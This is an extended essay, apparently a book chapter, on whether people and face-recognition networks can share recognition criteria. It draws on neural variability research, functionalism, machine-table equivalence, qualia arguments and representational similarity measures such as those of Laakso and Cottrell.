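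Like heat, extremes of acidity, oxygen or potassium disrupt the rhythm, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains, and the breakdowns take many forms. They need not be permanent. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor* reports that in another species of crab, the rhythm stopped near 0°C and came back when the circuit warmed up.

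Marder takes such breakdowns to reveal differences between animals that normal conditions hide. The quantities responsible for a breakdown are hard to identify in a living crab, but in a simulation every quantity can be read directly. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability in the Balance of Intrinsic*, Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) simulated pairs of cells that inhibit each other and so fire in turn. Their 750 model cells could form 281,625 pairs, about half of which alternated properly at some combination of synapse strengths. They then strengthened or weakened one type of channel at a time in 7,690 working circuits. Circuits that had behaved almost identically now responded very differently, and certain combinations of conductances predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular change.

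This resembles the case of the two rules for recognising Anna, which agreed on every photograph until somebody covered her scar. But covering the scar changes the input, whereas heating a circuit changes the system that receives it. If we ran the same face network on a phone and on a large server and heated both, they would probably fail at different temperatures even though they had been using the same cues. Physical perturbation is good evidence about how a system is built, but to learn which cues it uses, we have to change the faces.

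### How people differ from one another

Human brains vary in their larger features too. Textbook accounts of face recognition often mention the *fusiform face area*, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds more to faces than to other things. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, looked for it in brain scans of 1,053 people who had viewed faces, places, tools and body parts. The team marked the face-selective patches by hand in all 2,106 hemispheres:

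| Face-selective regions in this part of the brain | Share of hemispheres |
|---|---|
| Two, with a gap between them | 68.76% |
| Two, touching | 26.69% |
| One | under 5% |

In hemispheres with two regions, the points that responded most selectively to faces were an average of 2.27 centimetres apart. Some of the variation may come from the method. Chen and colleagues think many of the regions that appear to touch are probably separated by a gap too small for the scanner to show. Across a wider area of the brain, *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity* reports up to six face-selective regions in each hemisphere. These findings do not show that people with different layouts recognise faces differently, a question Chen and colleagues leave for later studies.

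Some evidence about what people do with a face comes from tracking their eyes. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* reviews an experiment by Peterson and Eckstein in which people identified faces while looking wherever they liked. Some preferred to look at the eyes and others at the nose. The experimenters then made them keep their gaze on one spot while a face appeared for a fifth of a second. People who preferred the nose did worse when they had to look at the eyes, and vice versa.

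*Stimulus size modulates idiosyncratic neural face identity discrimination* cites evidence that these habits remain stable over 18 months and that people with different habits can be equally accurate. So two people may be equally good at recognising Anna even though each would do worse with the other's way of looking at her.

Western observers usually look mainly at the eyes of a face, and East Asian observers look more at the region of the nose. This does not show that the two groups use different criteria, because someone who looks at the nose can still see the eyes. Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the 'Spotlight' Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, hid everything outside a small window that followed the viewer's gaze. When the window was 2 or 5 degrees wide, both groups looked at the eyes and the mouth. The groups therefore seem to use the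 same information but habitually look in different places to collect it.

In *Individual differences in human gaze behavior generalize from faces to objects*, Broda and de Haas (2024) analysed over a million fixations and found that people who look higher on faces also look higher on objects. Part of the habit is therefore not specific to faces, which is another reason for caution. In *Where You Look Is What You Get*, however, Demirkan, Broda and de Haas (2026) linked the height at which people usually look to biases in how they perceive a face, although their participants judged qualities such as trustworthiness and attractiveness, not identity.

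People probably differ in how much they rely on different parts of a face, but they may differ less in the cues they use than in where they look.

### Using one brain to predict another

If brains differ this much, a model of "the" human visual system has no single target to match. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, point out that the number of cells in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, can differ between people by a factor of two. They propose finding out how the responses of one brain relate to those of another, and then requiring the same relation between a model and a brain.

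An example with two cells per brain shows what such a relation might be. Suppose that Anna, Beth and a third woman, Carla, produce these firing rates in two viewers:

| Face | Viewer 1: cell A | Viewer 1: cell B | Viewer 2: cell C | Viewer 2: cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Beth | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Carla | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

No cell in the second brain behaves like a cell in the first. But the response of cell C in the second brain always equals A's response plus half of B's in the first, and D's always equals half of A's plus all of B's. Weighted sums of the first brain's responses therefore predict the second's perfectly, even though comparing the cells one by one would suggest that the brains had little in common.

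But if the formulas are allowed too much freedom, the wrong networks can fit the data, as they did in Avitan and Golan's simulations. Thobani and colleagues therefore look for the strictest set of formulas that still predicts one brain from another as accurately as possible, which they call the *inter-animal transform class*. A good candidate should also make the same brain area look similar in two individuals without making different areas look similar.

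The team could not search every possible set of formulas, so it compared several well-known ones. In recordings from 31 mice that saw 118 images, a strict method that matched individual cells predicted poorly. Weighted sums predicted better, and a version that also accounted for how a cell converts its input into firing predicted best. In scans of people who viewed 1,000 natural scenes, weighted sums again beat matching individual units. The strict method was also worse at telling brain areas apart, because it failed to match the same area across two individuals.

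Thobani and colleagues then replaced one of the brains with artificial networks. They insist on prediction in both directions, since that is possible between any two people. Several networks scored much alike when the team used them to predict human responses, but they differed clearly when the team predicted their responses from the human ones. A network can contain everything needed to predict a brain's responses and also much that has no counterpart in the brain, which only the second comparison reveals.

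This offers a better standard than premise 2, under which every difference between a network and a brain counts against the network. Under the new standard, a network fails only if it differs from people in ways that people do not differ from one another. The tests used natural scenes rather than a face recognition task, so they do not show whether any face network would pass. Even a network that passed might not use the same procedure as people.

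### What is left of the argument

In the strong version of the argument, any physical difference between two systems prevents them from sharing criteria. No two brains are physically the same, so no two people would share a criterion for recognising anyone. Anna's mother and father would have no criteria in common, even if their answers matched for every edit we made to her photographs.

A single brain also changes over time. *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* describes how crustacean nerve cells constantly replace or modify their ion channels while keeping their characteristic activity. Human nerve cells replace their proteins too. If any change in the parts were a change of criteria, Anna's father would recognise her by different criteria on Friday than on Monday.

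If any physical difference ruled out shared criteria, no two people would share them, and one person would not keep the same criteria from one week to the next. A sceptic could accept this, but the objection would then apply to people as much as to networks. Most people will find it easier to give up the assumption that any physical difference is enough to rule out shared criteria.

The amount of physical difference did not predict behaviour even among simulated lobster circuits. A sceptic who argues that only large differences count, and that a network is past the limit while other people are within it, therefore can't rely on the amount alone. We would need to know which differences change the cues or the procedure. Philosophers who believe in multiple realisation, the occurrence of one mental state in physically different systems, think that even a change of material might not change them.

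The weaker version of the argument still holds. People share ancestry and their brains develop in similar ways, so we have some reason to expect a common mechanism in two people before we test either of them. The scans by Chen and colleagues, which included 121 pairs of identical twins and 75 pairs of fraternal twins, offer modest support. The pattern of face selectivity was more alike in the identical pairs, which suggests that genes help to organise the regions that respond to faces, though it does not show that genes determine which cues a person uses. A network does not share our ancestry. It has something in common with us because it was trained on photographs of human faces, but it need not have learned our criteria, since the eyebrow rule and the scar rule both fitted the same photographs.

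Shared ancestry is also only a reason to expect similarity, and tests can prove that expectation wrong. The crabs share ancestry, but their circuits differ severalfold.

We can use the probabilities from the previous section to measure the effect of this head start. Suppose that, before any test, we put the chance of shared cues at 95% for two people and 20% for a person and a network. If both pairs agree on the easy test, neither probability changes much, so our confidence about the two people still comes almost entirely from what we believed beforehand. If both pairs also agree on the discriminating test, the probability rises above 99% for the two people and to about 72% for the person and the network. Agreement on a second, independent test of that kind would raise the latter to about 96%, slightly above the starting probability for the two people.

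## Can physically different systems be functionally equivalent?

Functionalists hold that a state counts as pain, or as recognising Anna, because of what causes it and what it causes, including its effects on other mental states. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, introduces the view with the example of a carburettor, which is whatever mixes fuel with air in an engine, regardless of the metal it is made from. If functionalists are right, a system of transistors could in principle be in the same mental state as a brain, provided that its parts affected one another in the right pattern.

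### Machine tables and octopuses

The classic statement of the view is *The nature of mental states* by the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), which dates from 1967. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism rather than a physical and chemical state of the brain. To make this precise, he borrowed the *machine table* from the theory of computation. A machine table lists a system's internal states and gives the probabilities of the possible outputs and next states for every combination of a state and an input. It does not specify what the system is made of, so the same table can describe a device with gears and a device with circuits.

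Putnam objected that defenders of the brain-state theory must find a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. They must do the same for every other psychological state. If even one state, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, the theory fails. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one does, though he admitted that this was not certain. Octopuses and mammals evolved virtually identical eyes from different kinds of cell, so evolution might also have arrived at a single physical basis for pain.

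Putnam wrote that similar behaviour gives us some reason to suspect that two systems have a similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect that they are physically alike. This comparison seems right, but even the first reason can be very weak, as it was with the eyebrow rule and the scar rule.

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) used an example from economics to explain how a science can find laws about physically different things. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives good money out of circulation. Every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, and it would be an accident "on a cosmic scale" if physics had a single category for all these payments. Fodor distinguished *token physicalism*, which holds that each individual mental event is a physical event, from *type physicalism*, which adds that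 each type of mental event corresponds to one type of physical event. Someone who accepts only token physicalism can say that recognising Anna is always a physical event, but not necessarily the same type of physical event in every viewer.

### Why functionalism is not behaviourism

Behaviourists also ignored what a system is made of, but they identified mental states with dispositions to behave. Putnam objected by describing two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut, one of which has also had its pain fibres cut. Neither animal can move, so they behave alike, but only one can feel pain. Anderson recalls another of Putnam's cases, a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain but never show it.

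People can also recognise a face without showing it. Suppose the police show a photograph of Anna to two witnesses, and both shake their heads. One has never seen her, while the other recognises her but wants to protect her. A functionalist can say how the witnesses differ, because the second is in a state that would have produced a different answer if the witness had not wanted to protect Anna. The main argument against behaviourism in Block and Fodor's *What Psychological States are Not* (1972) is that an organism's behaviour depends on its beliefs, desires, memories and present input all together, so we should not expect each state to have its own piece of behaviour.

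Functional equivalence therefore asks for more than weak equivalence. The outputs must match, and so must the causes and effects of the states inside.

### Two machines that keep track of Anna

Two machines can produce the same outputs even when their internal states differ. For example, both might output "unfamiliar" the first time Anna's face appears and "familiar" every time after that.

| Machine | Present state | Answer when Anna appears | Next state |
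|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | New | unfamiliar | Seen |
| Two-state | Seen | familiar | Seen |
| Three-state | New | unfamiliar | Seen A |
| Three-state | Seen A | familiar | Seen B |
| Three-state | Seen B | familiar | Seen A |

The two machines give the same output however many times Anna appears, but they go through different states. Over the first four sightings, the two-state machine is in New, Seen, Seen and Seen, while the three-state machine is in New, Seen A, Seen B and Seen A.

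According to Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, two procedures are strongly equivalent only if each state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever one procedure moves between two states, the other moves between their counterparts. The two New states pair up easily. If we then pair Seen with Seen A, the rule about moves fails, because the two-state machine stays in Seen while the three-state machine leaves Seen A for Seen B. Pairing Seen with Seen B fails in the same way. Every move matches only if we treat Seen A and Seen B as one state.

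The three-state machine gives the same answers in Seen A and Seen B, but the two states carry different information. The machine is in Seen A after an odd number of sightings and in Seen B after an even number. It doesn't use this difference, but an engineer who wired a lamp to Seen B would have a device that shows whether the count is even.

Physically different systems can be functionally equivalent, at least if they are simple and the level of detail is stated. A switch that flips when Anna first appears and stays flipped would fit the two-state table. So would a clerk who ticks a card when Anna first appears and looks for the tick from then on. The switch and the clerk are therefore functionally equivalent at this level of detail. Two machines with identical chips could run the two different tables, so being made of the same materials does not make systems functionally equivalent.

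The match must also cover what the systems would have done in other circumstances. Block imagines shouting "one" twice at a bucket of water. Afterwards we could call the bucket's condition at the first shout S1 and at the second S2, and treat the heat it exchanged each time as the answers "odd" and "even". The bucket would then fit the table of a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of ones. But if we had shouted something else, or nothing, the bucket would not have done what the table requires.

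### How finely should we describe them?

Seen A and Seen B can count as one state or two, so the machines are equivalent under one description but not under another. Philosophers call this the problem of grain, and it affects every claim of functional equivalence.

Block and Fodor showed that a machine table can describe systems too finely. If two people differ only in that one is more likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and the other "darn", their pains count as different types of state, because a machine table distinguishes states by their outputs. The difference also spreads to states that produce the same outputs. Suppose a copy of the two-state machine answers "known" instead of "familiar". Its Seen state then differs from the original's. Its New state gives the same answer as before but leads to a different type of Seen state, so New counts as different too, and the two machines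 have no state in common.

A description can also be too coarse. Putnam pointed out to Block and Fodor that if we count nothing as a change of state, everything fits the table of a machine that stays in a single state. A less extreme description, such as "an image comes in, the system compares it with something stored, and an answer goes out", is still too coarse because it is true of Anna's mother, of FaceNet and of a program that stores only an eyebrow. If we instead describe every multiplication, even the two designs that Schroff and colleagues tested are not equivalent to each other.

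One natural rule, merging any states that no sequence of inputs could distinguish, as we did with Seen A and Seen B, would make functional equivalence the same as weak equivalence. If two deterministic machines, from their starting states, always give the same outputs for the same inputs, the rule reduces both to the same smallest machine, even if one computes its answers and the other looks them up in a list. A functionalist who wants internal states to count therefore has to preserve some differences that never affect the answers, and needs a reason for preserving those and not others.

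Block and Fodor concluded that mental states are not the states in a machine table. One of their other reasons was that a person can recognise Anna and feel hungry at the same moment, whereas a machine of this kind is in only one state at a time. They left room for a broader functionalism, which is just the claim that mental states are defined by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another, but this version does not solve the problem of grain in general. Researchers comparing people and face networks can deal with the problem in practice by choosing the level of detail beforehand and explaining why it matters. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever level gives the verdict they want.

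### The case against multiple realisation

Much of the criticism of multiple realisation also stems from the problem of grain. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers had applied a double standard by describing psychological states coarsely, so that a person and an octopus could both be "hungry", and brain states finely, so that hardly any two brains could be in the same one. Human and octopus hunger presumably differ in many ways, and a description that included those differences might correspond to the differences between the brains. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists compare brain areas across species and use what an area does to help identify it, which would make little sense if function and structure were largely unrelated.

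Lawrence Shapiro illustrates his criticism with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not remove corks in interestingly different ways, because the metal does not affect how they work. A waiter's corkscrew, with its single lever, and a winged corkscrew do work differently, but they may have nothing in common except that they remove corks, which is true of corkscrews by definition. Running one face network on two kinds of chip is like changing the metal. A person and a face network are more like the two designs, and Shapiro's worry is that they may share only the task and its standard of correctness.

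Functional equivalence can also fall between these extremes. Both designs of corkscrew use a screw and a lever, and somebody who knew this could predict that each would fail on a crumbling cork. Similarly, a person and a network might share regularities that do not follow from the task, such as making more mistakes when the eyebrows are hidden. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

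*Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (Figdor, 2010) sets out four claims, distinguished by Thomas Polger, about which systems could be conscious. The weakest is that some creatures not exactly like us physically can be conscious. The second is that some creatures significantly different from us can be, and the third is that systems of indefinitely many physical compositions can be. The strongest is that any suitably organised system can be conscious, whatever its composition. Evidence for a weaker claim may not support a stronger one. For example, the variation among human brains supports the weakest claim but is almost no evidence about whether chips could be conscious.

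Figdor defends multiple realisation, but only in living creatures. She thinks none of Polger's four claims suits a debate about existing organisms, but that degeneracy, a concept neuroscientists already use, does. For example, several brain areas may each contribute a simple step to recognising an object. Which area performs which step may vary between individuals, or change after an injury, while the overall function stays the same.

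Figdor also explains why brain maps are awkward evidence in this dispute. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of 47 human areas was based only on the types of cells and their arrangement. Felleman and Van Essen's 1991 map of 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys was based partly on what cells respond to. If researchers identify an area partly by its function, finding that area in everyone is weak evidence that the function has the same physical basis in everyone. Researchers find the fusiform face area, for example, by looking for tissue that responds to faces. Figdor insists that the match between area and function is still a hypothesis, not a matter of definition. Visual cortex could turn out to process sound, and some studies have found that it does.

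Some of the early evidence for multiple realisation now looks weak. Block and Fodor relied partly on Karl Lashley's doctrine that almost any region of the cortex could serve almost any function, which, according to Figdor, even scientists who emphasise the whole brain now reject. Their more modest example, that an early injury can lead the right hemisphere to take over language, does not depend on that doctrine. They also argued that if psychological descriptions can apply to artefacts at all, some artefact will probably fit one without having the corresponding physiology. We cannot tell from the biological evidence, for or against multiple realisation, whether psychological descriptions can apply to a given face network.

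### Can evidence choose between rival procedures?

Once the level of detail is settled, researchers still have to find out which procedure a brain uses. Buller argues that evidence cannot decide this unless types of computational state correspond to types of brain state. If he is right, believers in multiple realisation could say that a person and a network might share a procedure, but they could never confirm it.

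Buller starts from the fact that if one procedure can do a task, indefinitely many others can too. He considers rival procedures that match human answers perfectly, including the mistakes, so errors cannot show which one people use. People's reports of their own thinking do not help much either. Buller cites experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people misjudged what had influenced their answers, and he adds that even an accurate report would leave out the elementary steps. The remaining evidence is how long people take to answer.

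Suppose a viewer takes 100 milliseconds to recognise Anna when her eyebrows are covered and 60 when her scar is covered. Compared with the scar-first procedure, these times seem to favour the eyebrows-first procedure, which needs two checks when her eyebrows are covered and one when her scar is covered.

Buller's reply, applied to this case, is that someone who believes in the scar-first procedure can explain the same times. On that view, covering the eyebrows leaves only the scar check, while covering the scar requires two checks. The single check took 100 milliseconds because a slower brain process carried it out than those that carried out the two checks, which took 30 milliseconds each. Nothing rules out this explanation if any suitable brain process can carry out a scar check.

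If type physicalism were true, every scar check would be the same type of brain process and take about the same time, so a scar check followed by an eyebrow check could not be quicker than a scar check alone. When two problems involve entirely different steps, Buller thinks we also need an independent account of which brain process carries out which step. He concludes that psychologists cannot work out the mind's procedures independently of neuroscience.

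One objection is that slow processes would have to occur by luck every time the eyebrows were covered. Buller agrees that this is improbable, but he holds that such regular times would be an accident without type physicalism, which alone gives us a principled reason to expect them.

This last step does not follow. To rule out the scar-first procedure, we only need to assume that each viewer's own scar checks take about the same time whichever feature is covered. That could be true because the same tissue in that viewer's brain performs every check, even if another viewer's brain uses a different process and runs at a different speed. Suppose we test 100 viewers and all of them are slower with the eyebrows covered. We can then rule out the scar-first procedure for each of them, even if no two share a type of brain process. Buller grants in a note that a correlation within one individual would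 let us confirm theories about that individual, but he objects that cognitive scientists are looking for regularities across the species. A hundred findings about individuals are good evidence for such a regularity.

The assumption of stable timing might be false. A patch over the eyebrows could make a picture look odd and slow down everything the viewer does. We could check by covering an irrelevant feature, such as an ear, and seeing whether that slows people just as much.

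Buller also concedes, crediting the psychologist Myra Smith, that in practice rival theories never make exactly the same predictions. His imaginary case is still fair, because he was asking about the logic of confirmation. Real theories of face recognition usually predict different answers for some edited photograph, and the actual answers alone are then evidence about which theory is right.

His argument still holds when neither answers nor response times differ. If Seen A and Seen B take equally long, no experiment from outside can distinguish the three-state machine from the two-state one. We would have to open the machine and know which physical condition counts as which state. This is possible in principle for a face network, but for the brain it would require the knowledge that Buller says psychologists need. Claims of a shared procedure therefore become harder to confirm as the procedure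 is described in more detail. Claims of shared cues do not require that knowledge, because a cue is defined by its effect on the answer.

### Would an equivalent system feel that it knew her?

People usually have a feeling of familiarity when they recognise someone they know. A functionalist who identifies all mental states with functional ones must say that a complete functional equivalent of the viewer would have the feeling too, which many philosophers doubt.

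Block and Fodor raised the possibility of absent *qualia* (the felt qualities of experience). They wrote that, for all we know, two states could have exactly the same causes and effects even though only one of them felt like anything. Functionalism would then imply that a creature could be in pain while feeling nothing, which they found totally unacceptable. They were less troubled that the same functional state might feel different to different people, since we could reasonably say that pain does not feel the same to everyone.

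Block later gave the objection a more vivid form. He describes a vast army of people, each in charge of one small part of the machine table for a human mind, who together control a robot body. The body would greet Anna just as her father does. Block asks whether the army would have experiences, and thinks functionalism is too liberal if it grants a mind to something that has none. He notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists make the same charge against behaviourists. The example depends on our finding it incredible that the army as a whole could feel anything. Our reaction is some evidence that it couldn't, but a brain is also made of a vast number of parts, none of which recognises Anna by itself, and we might find it just as incredible that a brain could feel anything if we didn't already know that it does.

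David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that functionally equivalent systems would have the same experiences. Suppose surgeons replace the cells in a viewer's brain one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the cells did, until the brain is all silicon and works as before. If the feeling of familiarity has gone, it either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually. It is hard to believe that replacing one cell could remove it. But if the feeling faded, there was a stage at which the viewer had only a trace of it but sincerely described it as vivid, because the chips preserved everything that leads to beliefs and speech. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

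He claimed only that absent qualia almost certainly do not occur under the actual laws of nature, not that they are inconceivable. A critic can reply that people make mistakes about their own minds, and that we have no experience of a brain with half its cells replaced. Even so, the argument makes it harder to defend the view that the material alone determines whether there is a feeling.

We can learn little about existing face networks from either side's argument. Chalmers's chips copy the brain cell by cell, and Block's army copies the whole functional organisation of a mind. FaceNet does neither, and it has nothing like the memories, wishes and feelings that recognition triggers in a person, so someone could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still hold that FaceNet feels nothing.

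We can test whether a viewer and a network use the same cues without settling whether the network feels anything. Suppose an experimenter thickens the eyebrows in 100 photographs of Anna, and the viewer and the network both stop answering "Anna" for the same 70. That would be evidence that both rely on her eyebrows. Anna's father and an old classmate presumably feel very different things when they see her picture, but the same experiment could show that they both rely on her eyebrows too.

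## Must two representations be identical, or is similarity enough?

A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, as an embedding in a face network stands for a face. Two people, or two separately trained networks, are unlikely to have identical representations. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued from the 1980s onwards that two systems can still share a concept if their representations are similar enough. Jerry Fodor and his colleague Ernie Lepore replied that similarity cannot replace identity, and that Churchland had no way of measuring similarity. The dispute is about all concepts, but Churchland took several of his main examples from networks that recognise faces.

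### A face as a position in a space

The embedding of Anna's first photograph, (0.8, 0.6), can also be read as a position, 0.8 along one axis and 0.6 along another. The activity of a layer with 80 units is a position in a space with 80 axes. The distance between two points in that space is just as easy to calculate as in two dimensions, although nobody can picture the space. Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, identifies a concept with a region of this space. As a network learns to recognise Mary, photographs of her come to produce points that lie close together, with the most typical near the centre.

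Churchland relied heavily on a face network built by the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell, which passed an image of 64 by 64 pixels to a middle layer of 80 units. After training, men's and women's faces occupied separate regions in the space of possible middle-layer activity, and women with mannish faces lay near the border. When a grey band covered a fifth of a picture of a woman named Mary, including her eyes, the network still identified her, and its middle layer represented her whole face roughly correctly, eyes included. Churchland concluded that the network had learned a good deal about how faces look, as well as which name to give each one.

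Each of the 80 units responded most strongly to a vague pattern spread over the whole image, and many of these patterns already looked something like a face. None of the units stood for a nose or a mouth. Churchland therefore denies that the concept of a face is built from simpler concepts such as "nose" and "eye", and adds that children can pick out faces well before they can pick out noses. But the nose could still be a cue for the network, because altering it changes pixels that many units respond to, and that may change the network's answer.

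If Churchland is right, the units in Anna's mother's brain may respond to quite different patterns from the units in her father's, but both parents share the arrangement of the regions, such as how far Anna's region is from Beth's compared with how far it is from Carla's.

### How to compare spaces with different axes

In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore objected that Churchland had explained only what it means for two concepts to be close together in one space. Anna's parents each have their own space. FaceNet's embeddings have 128 numbers and the middle layer of Cottrell's network has 80, so we can't subtract one list from the other. Even if the lists were the same length, the fifth unit in one network might not respond to the same thing as the fifth unit in the other. Fodor and Lepore concluded that before comparing the spaces, we would have to know when two axes have the same meaning, but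 similarity was supposed to replace sameness of meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed ignoring the axes and comparing distances. A system's *representational geometry* is the pattern of distances among its internal responses to a set of stimuli. To compare two geometries, we show both systems the same stimuli and record their responses. For each system, we then put the distance between every pair of responses in a table called a *distance matrix*. With *m* stimuli there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so three faces give three distances.

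The last step is to correlate the two sets of distances. If *a* stands for a distance in the first system and *b* for the distance between the same two stimuli in the second, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − mean of a)(b − mean of b) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(b − mean of b)²],

where Σ means "add up over all pairs". The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that two systems give these distances for three faces:

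| Pair | First system | Difference from mean | Second system | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Beth | 1 | −1 | 10 | −10 |
| Beth and Carla | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Anna and Carla | 3 | 1 | 30 | 10 |

The top of the fraction is 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. The bottom is √(2 × 200) = 20, so r is 1, the highest possible value. The calculation does not use the number of axes or their meaning. Rotating, reflecting or enlarging either set of points would not change the result.

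Churchland proposed a different measure in 1998. For each pair, he divides the difference between the two distances by their sum, then averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. In our example the three fractions are 9/11, 18/22 and 27/33, which all equal 0.82, so the similarity is only 0.18. The two measures give different results because Churchland's depends on overall scale and correlation does not. If we first divided each system's distances by their mean, his measure would also give 1.

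Correlation also ignores some differences in shape. Distances of 11, 12 and 13 would correlate perfectly with distances of 1, 2 and 3, although the first set makes a nearly equilateral triangle and the second puts all three faces on a straight line. Researchers have since devised many more measures, but according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, what it means for two neural systems to be alike is still an open question.

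### Networks that learned the names of colours

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They described each sample in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species:

| Encoding | What the network received | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The strength of the light at 12 wavelengths, scaled from 0 to 1 | 12 |
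| Binary | The same 12 readings as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | The same 12 readings, each spread over five units | 60 |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's place in the list | 3 |

The sequential encoding contains no measurement of light. Networks could still learn from it because the samples were listed by colour, with 115 reds first and then 120 yellows.

In the first experiment, every network had three *hidden units*, the units in its middle layer. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, from different random starting points. Networks trained on the same encoding developed very similar geometries, with all correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8. They were lower when one of the two networks was trained on the sequential encoding.

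Similarity between the networks' middle layers is more impressive when their inputs were more different. The real and Gaussian encodings correlated at nearly 1 before any training, so there was hardly any difference to reduce. The binary encoding correlated with the other two at only about 0.6, and in those comparisons the middle layers were clearly more alike than the inputs.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934, whether they were trained on light readings or on positions in the list. Their correlations with the geometry of their inputs averaged only 0.23 and 0.33, so they had not simply copied it. This answers the 1992 objection well as far as the number of axes is concerned, since a space with three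 axes and a space with ten can be compared and may have almost the same geometry.

However, the correlation between networks trained on light readings and networks trained on list positions was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained the networks for less time than in the first experiment. Another possible reason is that list positions show where the reds end and the yellows begin, but not that one red is slightly more orange than another. In either case, learning the same five colour names did not guarantee a similar geometry.

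Two networks can also have a high overall correlation but differ within each category. Suppose both are given three reds and three blues, and in both every red is 10 away from every blue. The distances between the three pairs of reds are 2, 3 and 4 in the first network, but 4, 3 and 2 for the same pairs in the second, and likewise for the blues. The correlation is −1 within each colour, yet 0.96 over all 15 distances. Laakso and Cottrell gave no separate figures for distances within a colour, so we can't tell how much of the similarity they found came from separating the five colours, which all the networks had learned to do.

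Neuroscientists later adopted the same kind of comparison for brain recordings, as in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008). However, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

### Similar in what respect?

In 1998 Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore disagreed in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). Part of their case would apply to any measure of similarity, however good. Identical things are the same in every respect, but things that are merely similar are similar in some respect, and it can matter which. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but it doesn't follow that cats are similar to explosions.

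Small differences can also have large effects on what people do. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one, and Fodor and Lepore point out that telling such situations apart is a large part of what minds are for. They add that someone may care a great deal which of two similar twins they marry.

Two networks can represent faces almost identically and still disagree about whether two photographs show the same person. Suppose Anna has an identical twin, Ella, and two networks each process one photograph of each of 100 people, including the sisters. Both answer "same person" when the distance between two photographs is below 0.2. The networks give the same distance for 4,949 of the 4,950 pairs. The exception is Anna and Ella, whose photographs are 0.3 apart in the first network and 0.1 apart in the second, perhaps because only the first responds to a mole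 on Ella's cheek. If the distances average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between the two networks' distances is about 0.9999. But only the second network would let Ella unlock Anna's phone.

Either network would be good enough to sort a wedding album from a family without twins. The correlation summarises all 4,950 pairs, so a single pair hardly affects it, however much that pair matters to Anna.

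Two systems may use different cues even if their representations have identical geometries. The eyebrow rule and the scar rule can each represent a photograph as a single number, 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. On the unaltered album, the two systems give the same number to every photograph, so all the distances between photographs match and the correlation is 1. Requiring identical representations rather than similar ones therefore wouldn't tell us whether two systems share a cue, unless the comparison included photographs with one feature and not the other.

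We shouldn't demand identity throughout, either. Anna's father can tell the twins apart and a neighbour can't, but that is no reason to deny that he and the neighbour recognise Beth in the same way. Fodor and Lepore think that nobody has a workable account of when two concepts are identical. But their argument does show that a claim of similarity is incomplete until somebody says in what respect the two systems are similar.

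### Neurons or meanings?

Fodor and Lepore's other main complaint was that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a network's activation space, each axis gives the activity of one unit. In a *semantic space*, each axis is a property that things can be represented as having, such as nose width. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how two systems with different numbers of units could be in similar states, but Fodor and Lepore wanted to know how two minds with different beliefs could have similar concepts. They compared Laakso and Cottrell's question to asking how a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which is a fair question but not specifically about meaning.

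In one of their examples, one person classifies things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. Another uses the same three scales plus a fourth, for how animate things are, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The two agree about rocks on every scale they share, but it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock.

This is a good objection to comparing only the shared scales, but a weaker one to comparing distances, because we can measure distances in each person's full space. The second person's belief puts rocks farther from lifeless things such as feathers, which would normally lower the correlation. But a test with only rocks might miss the difference, so the test has to include feathers or something else that the person considers less lively.

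We also can't use the method to decide how much difference is too much. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people whose concepts of Nebraska are alike, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. A correlation would measure the difference, but we couldn't tell from it whether the concepts are still similar enough. For face recognition, at least, we can compare the correlation with the one between two people who see the same photographs.

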